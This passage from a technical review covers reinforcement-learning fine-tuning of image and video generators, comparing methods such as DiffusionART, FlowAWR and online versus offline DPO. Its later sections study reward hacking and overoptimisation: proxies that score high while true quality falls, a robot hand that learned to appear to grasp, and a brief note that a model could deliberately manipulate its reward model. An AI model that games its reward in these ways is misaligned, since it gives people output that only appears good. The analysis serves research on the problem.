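Here $\bar x_0$ is the average image, and dividing by the root mean square of the entries of $C$ gives $G$ the same size for every reward. With two images, $G$ points from the worse one to the better one. The training target at every point the sampler visited for that prompt is $v_{\text{old}} - G$, with a minus sign because generation subtracts the velocity.

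The method splits each batch in two and makes two updates towards the same targets, so the second update includes a pull back towards the starting velocity, which replaces the slow copy. It also skips any point where the velocity has already moved far and the second update would move it further.

Using one direction for all points is a rough approximation. It matches the covariance at $t = 1$, but at later steps, different half-finished images may need different changes. DiffusionART therefore weights each point by $t$, which favours the noisy early steps. In the text-rendering task, a version with only one update learned quickly and then slowly deteriorated, while the version with two updates remained stable. Removing the unwanted push was therefore not enough for lasting stability. The score of DiffusionNFT with two updates and no slow copy fell briefly to nearly zero before recovering.

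On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART was about as efficient as DiffusionNFT was with task-specific settings. On the larger FLUX.1-dev, Wan and colleagues kept DiffusionNFT's settings from the smaller model, and after 500 steps DiffusionART scored 97% on GenEval and DiffusionNFT 85%. This supports the claim that DiffusionART needs less tuning, but DiffusionNFT might have done better if it had been tuned for FLUX.1-dev.

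### Results on HunyuanVideo

Wan and colleagues also trained HunyuanVideo, which has 13 billion parameters. Each round used 32 prompts with eight videos each, and a model called VideoReward scored the videos. The training reward gave weights of 7 to matching the prompt, 2 to visual quality and 1 to motion quality. The final evaluation gave these scores:

| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
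|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.20 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 3.15 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.92 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| DiffusionNFT, no slow copy | 5.54 | 1.84 | −4.48 |
| DiffusionNFT | 6.83 | 2.68 | 2.10 |
| DiffusionART | 8.97 | 4.22 | 2.11 |

Flow-GRPO-Fast trains on only some of the sampling steps. Training was unstable in the run without a slow copy, and the score weighted most heavily in training fell far below the original model's.

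DiffusionART needed fewer GPU hours than DiffusionNFT, but the size of the saving depended heavily on the chosen target. DiffusionART reached a visual-quality score of 5.5 during training in 63 GPU hours, while DiffusionNFT took 1,401, about 22 times as many. However, 5.5 is only slightly above the original model's score in the table. In another comparison, the reward gave equal weight to visual and motion quality and ignored the prompt. There, DiffusionART used one-twelfth of the GPU hours to match the average reward that DiffusionNFT reached late in training. To reach a motion score of 3, DiffusionNFT needed 3.9 times as many GPU hours as DiffusionART.

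A version trained only on which of two videos VideoReward scored higher also worked. When trained on visual quality alone, it reached 12.2 with two videos per prompt and 12.1 with eight, and using two took less than a third of the GPU time. On a separate model that animates a still image, DiffusionART reached a motion score of 6 in 46 GPU hours, while Flow-GRPO-Fast took 220.

VideoReward supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores, so these results show how quickly each method raises the VideoReward score, but not whether people would prefer the videos.

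### FlowAWR and centred reward distillation

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlowAWR*, begin with the ideal distribution behind exponential weighting, which is proportional to $\exp(\tau r(x))\,q(x)$. They derive its velocity field and train towards it with a separate target for each image:

$$v_{\text{old}} + A\,(u - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad A = \frac{\exp(\tau r)}{\text{group mean of } \exp(\tau r)} - 1$$

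The exact formula would divide by the average of $\exp(\tau r)$ over the images that could have produced $x_t$. The group mean is a practical substitute for that average. FlowAWR sets $1/\tau$ to the standard deviation of the rewards, so $\tau$ adapts to their scale.

Fu and colleagues contrast their varying coefficient $A$ with the fixed coefficients $\pm 1/\kappa$ in DiffusionNFT's two targets. But those two targets combine into one with a coefficient of $(2w-1)/\kappa$, which also varies with the reward. The real difference is the shape of the curve. Using the group's own standard deviation for FlowAWR, and $\kappa = 1$ and $S = 0.5$ for DiffusionNFT, the four signs get these coefficients:

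| Text in the image | Reward | DiffusionNFT | FlowAWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 1.00 | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| OPEM | 0.75 | +0.38 | +0.11 |
| OPNE | 0.50 | −0.13 | −0.44 |
| Illegible | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.85 |

FlowAWR concentrates the pull on the best image. It reached a PickScore of 24.12 in 1,200 rounds, while DiffusionNFT reached 23.82 in 2,000. On text rendering, FlowAWR was 5.2 times faster than DiffusionNFT with general settings, based on the learning curves. The gap was smaller when DiffusionNFT used settings tuned for that task, with FlowAWR taking 260 rounds and DiffusionNFT 400 to reach nearly the same accuracy. FlowAWR also collapsed when Fu and colleagues removed the slow copy. Wan and colleagues' analysis would predict this, because $A$ averages zero over a group but not at each point $x_t$, so part of the unwanted push remains.

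*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same ideal distribution but trains the model to match rewards. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \frac{1}{\tau}\log Z$$

where $p$ is the ideal distribution. The constant $Z$ is too hard to compute, but it is the same for all images made for one prompt. Subtracting a group average from both sides therefore removes it. If two images have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, their log-ratios should differ by $0.4\tau$, whatever $Z$ is.

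The method still has to estimate each log-ratio. It adds noise to the finished image and compares how well the current model and a reference copy predict the velocity. If the current model's squared error is smaller, the image counts as more probable under that model than under the reference. Training uses two slowly updated copies of the model. One generates samples, and the other, which updates more slowly, serves as the reference. If the reference followed the model too closely, the log-ratios would shrink towards zero and leave little to learn from. A penalty also keeps the model close to the guided version of the original.

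Zhu and colleagues trained a model on text rendering and then tested it with other scores. Their method reached 92% text accuracy with an ImageReward score of 0.87, the same ImageReward score as the original model with guidance. DiffusionNFT reached 97% text accuracy, but its ImageReward score was −0.81. Most of that gap in ImageReward existed before training, since Zheng and colleagues measured −0.58 for the untrained model without guidance. The penalty in Zhu and colleagues' method teaches the model to imitate guided images, which probably accounts for much of its advantage in ImageReward.

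When Zhu and colleagues let the reference copy update quickly, the text reward rose faster, but training overoptimised it, and the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds.

### Differentiating through the reward

All the methods so far use only the reward's value. If the reward is differentiable, as it is for a neural network such as PickScore, training can also pass the reward's gradient back through the sampler to the generator's weights. In large models, the gradient must also pass through the decoder. Three methods pass the gradient back in different ways.

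- ReFL, from the 2023 paper that introduced ImageReward, stops at a partly noisy image and jumps to an estimate of the finished one, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. It differentiates the reward of that estimate.
- DRaFT, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2023, finishes the image normally and differentiates through the sampling steps. Doing this for every step takes too much memory, so a shorter version uses only the last few.
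- Adjoint Matching, from 2024, carries the reward gradient backwards along the path from the finished image. It then uses regression to train the velocity to match the result.

Policy-gradient methods estimate the same gradient by trial and error. If $z$ is standard normal noise, Stein's identity states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x + \sigma z)\,z\,] = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\,\nabla r(x + \sigma z)\,]$$

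For example, if $r(x) = 3x$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, adding noise $\sigma z$ to $x = 1$ gives a reward of 3.3 for $z = +1$ and 2.7 for $z = -1$. The average of reward times $z$ is 0.3, which is $\sigma$ times the slope of 3. Zheng and colleagues use this identity to show that Flow-GRPO's update is a noisy estimate of the update obtained by differentiating through the reward.

An image has many thousands of entries, so random trials estimate the reward's gradient slowly, while an exact gradient shows at once how changing each entry affects the reward. This is a reason to expect gradient methods to exploit a flawed reward faster. The gradient includes any pattern that raises the reward network's score, even one that people would not notice or would dislike. This argument is still theoretical, and a fair test would need to compare true quality at equal proxy reward.

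Access to the reward's gradient doesn't guarantee faster training. On HunyuanVideo, DiffusionART raised visual and motion quality in fewer updates than ReFL. ReFL generated one video per prompt while DiffusionART generated eight, but ReFL had to differentiate through the reward model, the decoder and the final sampling step.

### A common target

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of these methods train towards the same target. Suppose we want the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. At a noisy point $x_t$, the ideal model's density has the gradient

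$$\nabla \log p^*(x_t) = \nabla \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V(x_t), \qquad V(x_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t\right]$$

The average is over the images the reference model could produce from $x_t$, so $V$ is higher at points that tend to lead to high-reward images. A flow model's velocity determines the gradient of its log-density, so training towards this target is a form of velocity regression. Nobody can compute $\nabla V$ exactly for images, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

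| Method | Estimate of $\nabla V$ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward gradient at a one-jump guess | Biased when $x_t$ is very noisy |
| DRaFT, last few steps | Reward gradient through those steps | Ignores the earlier steps |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Reward times the noise added at the step | Needs many samples |
| TempFlow-GRPO | The same, averaged over six branches | Costs more per step |

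Adjoint Matching also fits this form. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not reduce to it exactly. Lee and colleagues interpret DiffusionNFT as a kind of reward-weighted regression.

The errors were measured on a two-dimensional problem where $\nabla V$ can be calculated. Gradients from one-step guesses were badly biased at noisy points. Estimates from full paths, which multiply the reward by the noise, were unbiased but needed far more samples. Subtracting the average reward reduced their error without requiring more samples.

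The comparison led to simpler and faster versions of several methods. For GenEval, Lee and colleagues branched only at the first four of ten steps, because those steps settle the layout. The model reached 97% with about a fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute, although they estimated TempFlow-GRPO's compute from its published results. For two gradient methods, they replaced the reward gradient at the guess with the gradient at the finished image and gave more weight to early steps. Rewards then rose much faster. Both methods also trained an extra network to correct errors in the guess, but its output was negligible, and removing it saved time with little or no loss.

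These changes make training more efficient but do not make the reward more accurate. In the GenEval run, the average CLIP score rose from 0.289 to 0.316, while PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. Lee and colleagues say PickScore fell because GenEval gives higher scores to plain images that its detector recognises easily.

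## What do fresh samples add to a fixed dataset?

Most of the methods so far generate new images as the model changes. It takes less compute to collect pairs of images once, record which image in each pair people preferred, and train on those pairs without generating more. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works this way. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO.

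### Learning from stored pairs

Like Zhu and colleagues' method, DPO uses the fact that, for the ideal model, the difference between two images' rewards is $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The logistic rule behind PickScore and similar reward models predicts choices from that difference alone, so the generator's log-ratios can replace a reward model. Training adjusts the generator until its log-ratios predict the recorded choices.

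Those log-ratios are expensive to compute for finished images. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, a 2026 paper, sets out how Diffusion-DPO gets round this. Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole path from noise to image, and ordinary prediction errors then stand in for the probabilities of the steps. For a flow model, we add noise to each image and measure how much better the model predicts the velocity $u = \varepsilon - x_0$ than the reference does:

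$$\delta(x_0) = \|v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - u\|^2 - \|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - u\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(b_t\,(\delta(x_0^+) - \delta(x_0^-))\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_0^+$ is the preferred image of a pair, $x_0^-$ is the rejected one, and $b_t$ is $\beta$ times a factor that depends on the time and the number of steps. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant, D3PO, that gets its noisy images from the model's own sampler instead of adding noise to finished images.

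Suppose $b_t = 20$ and the reference has an error of 1.00 on both images of a pair. Before training, the model has the same errors and the loss is 0.69. If its error falls to 0.98 on the preferred image and rises to 1.03 on the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.31. But errors of 1.02 and 1.07 give the same loss. The loss can therefore fall while the model gets worse at producing both images, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected one. The pair contains no information about what the model should produce instead.

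The pairs also go out of date. *SAIL* (2026) describes how this happens with image generators, where the model keeps changing while the pairs stay the same. For example, a pair that penalises five-legged horses teaches the model little once it has stopped drawing them. If the model then starts to draw plastic-looking skin, there may be no pair that penalises this. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that DPO is unsuitable when the pairs cover the possible answers poorly.

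### Running out of good examples

A small calculation shows how much a fixed set can limit training. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, its reward is also $x$, and the pre-trained model's images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Weighting by $\exp(\tau x)$ raises the mean by $\tau$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With unlimited samples, one reweighting at $\tau = 5$ and five rounds at $\tau = 1$ both give a mean of 5.

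The best image in a fixed set of 1,000 will score about 3.2. At $\tau = 5$ a handful of images carry nearly all the weight, so the new mean is about 3, and no weighting can raise it above the best image's score. An online loop with 1,000 fresh images per round does better. The first round at $\tau = 1$ moves the mean to about 1, with the weighted batch equivalent to about 370 equally weighted images. The improved model generates the next batch, so high scores are more common, and the mean moves to about 2. After five rounds and 5,000 images the mean is about 5. The original model would have to produce about 3.5 million images to yield even one scoring above 5.

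This depends on the model generalising. I have assumed that it learns a whole bell curve from each batch, so some of its new images score higher than any it trained on. A model that only reproduced its training images could never get past 3.2.

### Comparisons on image generators

In Fan and colleagues' even-digit experiment, the only difference between the two algorithms is that the offline one always samples images from the pre-trained model, while the online one samples from the current model. Under the assumptions that gave 88% even digits after one full round at $\tau = 1$, offline training can never exceed that share, which corresponds to an average reward of 0.76. Online training would reach an average reward of 0.96 after the equivalent of two full rounds and 0.995 after three. Fan and colleagues describe the offline result as sub-optimal, although they show the gap only in learning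 curves.

Half of the original model's digits are already even, so the digit task does not test what happens when good examples are scarce. Offline training at $\tau = 3$ should also reach 0.995. The online loop's advantage here is that it keeps increasing the reward without a steeper weight.

When Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three rival methods, they also ran an offline version of each rival, once with PickScore as the reward and once with GenEval. The rivals generated groups of the same size as Flow-GRPO's and differed in how they used them:

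| Method | Use of the 24 images |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on the best image |
| Reward weighting | Weights every image by a softmax of the rewards |
| DPO | Treats the best image as preferred and the worst as rejected |

The offline versions always generated images with the pre-trained model, while the online versions periodically switched to the latest model. Online DPO beat offline DPO, though Liu and colleagues report only curves, not final scores. Since the offline version also received new images at every step, online DPO's advantage came from which model made the images, not how many there were. Online DPO was sensitive to $\beta$, and training could collapse when $\beta$ was very small.

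Fresh images help reward weighting because each round starts from a new distribution, which moves the target. Why they help DPO is less obvious, because its target is the ideal model for a fixed reference and a fixed $\beta$, whichever images are in the pairs. If the pairs covered every kind of image and the choices followed the logistic rule, offline and online training should end at the same model. Fresh pairs probably help DPO because they test the log-ratios on images the model now makes, where mistakes affect its output most.

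Training on fresh images can also make a model worse. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained SDXL, an older diffusion model, on its own images. The model made eight images per prompt, in 10 steps each. Five automatic scorers ranked them, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed a pair. After online DPO, the model's images beat the original model's in 72% to 75% of comparisons, averaged over the same five scorers. After online supervised fine-tuning on the best images, the model's images won only 38% to 43%. Hu and colleagues blame the low quality of 10-step images, because supervised fine-tuning copies their flaws, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two images that are both rough.

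Hu and colleagues' own method lets DPO's reference move part of the way with the model. Its target after each round is

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\gamma}\; p_{\text{prev}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times (\text{preference factor})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous model. With $\gamma = 1$ this is online DPO. If the preference factor were the same in every round, its total effect would approach $1/\gamma$ times that of a single round. At $\gamma = 1/2$ the effect would double and then stop growing, while at $\gamma = 0$ it would compound without limit, as in reward weighting. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing $\gamma$ from 1 to 1/2 raised the ImageReward score from 0.69 to 0.89 and left the CLIP score unchanged. Both scorers had helped to choose the training pairs, so this shows better optimisation and not necessarily better images.

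### Evidence from language models

The proxy that scores fresh outputs in online training usually learns from the same stored pairs that an offline method uses directly, so it is not obvious that online training adds information. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using language models and a known gold reward. The gold reward was a preference model with 11 billion parameters, which labelled all the pairs and judged the final results. The online method trained a smaller proxy on those labels and then trained a generator on the proxy's choices between fresh answers. The offline method trained the generator on the labelled pairs. Both used the same loss, a close relative of DPO's.

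At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online generators usually won more comparisons under the gold judge than the offline ones. Their peak performance was also higher on all four datasets, though both methods overoptimised if training went on long enough.

To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. Although the text was exactly the same, this barely helped, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Pairs written by the finished online model, which was much better than the starting one, did not close the gap either. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. The pairs seem to need to resemble the model's current output, though not exactly, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

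When they trained only on the better answer of each pair, however, shuffled online data worked about as well as true online training. Reward weighting, like this loss, only pulls a model towards the samples it trains on, so a shortage of good examples may explain most of why it does worse offline. Larger generators narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it.

Later work supports the main finding and suggests that the samples need not be very fresh. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training answers to the latest version. They tested the trained model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on general requests, where GPT-4 judged its replies.

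| Replacement of the generating model | Math500, correct | AlpacaEval, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47% | 27% |
| Never (offline) | 54% | 53% |
| Every 100 steps | 59% | not tested |
| Every 10 steps | 57% | 82% |
| Every step (online) | 59% | 83% |

On mathematics, replacing the model every 100 steps was enough to get the full benefit. GRPO, which was always online, scored 58% and 75%.

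### The price of staying online

Generating the images adds the most compute. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, one new pair requires 80 runs of the network (eight images of 10 steps each), or 160 with classifier-free guidance, and 40 scores. Training on the pair once takes four forward passes (the model and the reference each process both images) and two backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about eight forward passes. Offline training needs only the compute for those eight, and it can reuse a pair many times.

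An online loop also has to keep the reward model running, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists having to host several large models among the drawbacks of such a loop. Less frequent replacement helps because many machines can then generate samples in parallel without waiting for each update. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics cards for training and, in most runs, eight for generation.

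An automatic judge can score samples quickly, but people are slow. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods may have to consult the judge throughout training. Annotation for ImageReward took two months, which would be a long delay between training rounds.

An automatic judge may also become less reliable as the model changes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold judge less often as the generator moved away from the stored pairs. This can make offline training the better choice. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled the training pairs for a larger one. The larger model's fresh answers were unlike those the small model had learned to judge, and training with the small model's labels worked consistently better offline.

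### Mixing old and new samples

Periodic replacement is the simplest compromise, but the best interval depends on the method. DiffusionNFT, for example, needed a slowly updated copy of the model to stay stable. Another option is to generate one batch of new pairs before training starts or resumes and mix it with older data, which avoids calling the judge during training.

*Diffusion-APO* (2026) pairs old samples with new ones to train video generators. Its "half-online" method takes a stored video that people have labelled good or bad and generates one new video for the same prompt. The new video counts as rejected if the stored one is good, and as preferred if the stored one is bad. This needs no judge and only one new video per pair. The labels should become less accurate as the model improves, because a new video that is better than a good stored one still counts as rejected.

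A model can also label its own samples, using the log-ratios from DPO as a reward. *SAIL* presents this as attractive for image generation, where good preference data are hard to collect. One reason for caution is that none of the language models Tang and colleagues trained could rank its own answers significantly better than chance, even after online training.

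## What goes wrong when the reward is an imperfect measure of quality?

By Theorem 2, repeated reward weighting drives the average proxy reward towards its maximum, whatever the proxy measures. If it is slightly wrong, the loop amplifies the proxy's errors along with real quality. The harm depends on where the errors lie and how long training continues.

### When is a proxy hackable?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average gold reward. Almost no proxy is unhackable. For example, if sketches, watercolours and oil paintings of a lighthouse have gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.6, the proxy ranks all three correctly. But when a model moves from shares of 60%, 30% and 10% to shares of 51%, 49% and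 0%, its average proxy reward rises from 0.21 to 0.245 while its average gold reward falls from 0.25 to 0.245. Because both averages are linear functions of the shares, some change in the shares will raise the proxy reward and lower the gold reward unless one reward is constant or the two differ only in scale and offset.

A definition that nearly every proxy fails is of little practical use. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the result of optimisation with the starting point. Write $r$ for the proxy reward, $g$ for the gold reward and $q$ for the reference model's distribution. The proxy is hackable if

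$$\mathrm{Corr}_{x \sim q}\big(r(x), g(x)\big) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[g(x)] < \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[g(x)]$$

where $p^*$ is a distribution that maximises the average proxy reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the second condition in the same way. The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as $-g$. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre result does not count as hacking if it is at least as good as the reference model.

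In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. But optimising average speed made commutes longer than they were under the original driving policy.

For an image generator, $p^*$ contains only the images with the highest proxy score. The proxy is therefore hackable if people would rather have a typical image from the pre-trained model than the image to which the reward model gives its top score. A high correlation on the pre-trained model's images does not rule this out. Suppose one lighthouse in a thousand is garish, with colours so strong that people would score it 0, but the reward model gives it 1.5. The other images get exactly the scores they deserve: 0 for sketches (60%), 0.5 for watercolours (30%) and 1 for oil paintings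 (9.9%). Exponential weighting at $\tau = 1$ then gives these results:

| Rounds | Garish images | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Correlation of proxy and gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 59% | 1.29 | 0.40 | −0.96 |
| 15 | 95% | 1.47 | 0.05 | −1.00 |

The correlation starts at 0.99, yet the proxy is hackable. The last column also explains when the gold reward turns. Let $s = N\tau$, so that the model's distribution is $p_s(x) \propto e^{s\,r(x)}\,q(x)$. The derivative of $\log p_s(x)$ with respect to $s$ is $r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_s}[r]$, which gives

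$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{p_s}\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{p_s}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_s}(r, g)$$

The average gold reward rises for exactly as long as the proxy and gold rewards are positively correlated among the images the model currently generates. The correlation among the pre-trained model's images determines only how the gold reward changes at the start of training.

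Overoptimisation begins well before the model becomes worse than it was at the start. In this example, the gold reward peaks around round 5 but does not fall below its initial value until round 12.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

The proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and an error, $r(x) = g(x) + e(x)$. After $N$ rounds, training has multiplied an image's original probability by $\exp(N\tau g(x))\exp(N\tau e(x))$, up to a constant factor. Error and quality affect the probability in the same way, so an image that the reward model overrates by 0.5 gains probability as fast as one that is really better by 0.5.

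This selection does different amounts of harm depending on the kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with random noise that has nothing to do with quality. If gold reward and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an image rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

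for each point of proxy reward. With equal variances, an image that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but the other half is real. With this kind of error alone, gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

Noise alone would not make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model learns to score length highly, which is accurate for ordinary answers. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. The same could happen with vivid colour in images. People may prefer the more colourful of two ordinary photographs, but a dataset of ordinary photographs does not show when colour becomes excessive.

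A feature can also correlate with quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that aren't necessarily more informative. Gao and colleagues also mention that a model could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They thought the language models in their experiments were too weak to do this and caution that their results may not hold for models that can.

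*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), hypothesises that among outputs with the same score, training tends to find those that are easiest to produce. Very different outputs can get the same score because a reward model compresses many qualities into one number. Making every picture more saturated is probably a simpler change for a network than learning how many fingers a hand has, so if both earn the same reward, the network will usually learn saturation first. The hypothesis fits the failures researchers have seen in images.

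### The overoptimisation curve in language models

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model can move before quality falls. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy and tracked the scores that the gold-standard model gave.

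Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$ be the distance from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each proxy. The peak is where the derivative, $a - b - b\log d$, equals zero. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, this is at $d = e \approx 2.7$, where the gain is about 1.36. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, and from there on the model is worse than when it started. For any $a$ and $b$, the curve returns to zero at $e$ times the distance of the peak. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

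They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here the curve was $d\,(a - b\,d)$. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the same proxy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier.

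The distance $d$ is useful for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning reached a similar gain to best-of-$n$ at a much larger KL divergence. A model can also change in ways that neither reward measures, which increases $d$ without changing either score.

The formula also predicts what happens if developers replace the reward model during training. Suppose that each of $k$ fresh reward models guides an equal share of the distance. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

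$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Using two reward models in succession would double both the best distance and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. It must fail when the number of reward models, $k$, is large, because the distance covered with each one would be too short for the original formula to hold.

Methods without a separate reward model also suffer from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

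The main weakness of Gao and colleagues' experiment is its gold standard. The proxy and gold models had the same architecture and probably shared some mistakes, so outputs that exploited those mistakes would have been scored as good. The experiment also left out the gap between what people choose and what they want. That gap appeared in an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

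### How much distance do human comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_g$. A prompt makes a random fraction $f$ of those answers relevant, and the developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons. If the KL divergence from the starting model is at most $D = d^2$, the average gain in gold reward satisfies

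$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_g\sqrt{2\,\min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2fM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits, the first of which comes from how far the distribution can move. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_g$ upwards by $m$ produces a KL divergence of $m^2/(2\sigma_g^2)$, so a maximum divergence of $D$ allows a shift of up to $\sigma_g\sqrt{2D}$. The proof shows that no other change within the same maximum increases the mean more.

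The second limit is the amount of information in the comparisons. They include at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2fM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and provide no information about any others. Even a developer who could identify the best of those $2fM$ answers would gain only about $\sigma_g\sqrt{2\log(2fM)}$, since the best of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean.

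The KL budget should therefore grow like $\log(fM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one moves the model further than the comparisons can support. If $f = 1$, the logarithm is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000, so collecting 500 times as much data roughly doubles the safe budget and raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They applied best-of-$N$ selection with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward for each number of pairs $M$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The returns to more data clearly diminish fast. The exact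 form is less certain, because $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels.

The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so optimising it too hard brings no further gain but does no harm. Real reward models make systematic errors, which cause the downward part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The experiments used best-of-$N$ and exponential reweighting of stored answers, without training a generator. They measured the height of the peak, so the advice on the KL budget is based mainly on the theory.

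If the rule carried over to images with $f = 1$, the 1.17 million comparisons behind HPSv3 would support only about 18% more KL divergence than the 137,000 behind ImageReward. This is because the natural logarithms of the two dataset sizes are 14.0 and 11.8.

### Janus-Pro under four rewards

We don't yet know whether image generators follow either law. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed training curves, but they plot scores against training steps instead of KL, so they can show that quality falls but not at what KL distance.

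They trained Janus-Pro, which is not a flow model. It generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. (This should make a KL curve easier to measure, because the model gives the exact probability of every sequence.) They tried four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
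- a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Hong and colleagues scheduled each run for about 3,000 steps but show only the first 1,200 of the HPS run, because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. During training they tracked eight scores, including some that no run used as a reward.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
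|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct composition, match to the prompt |
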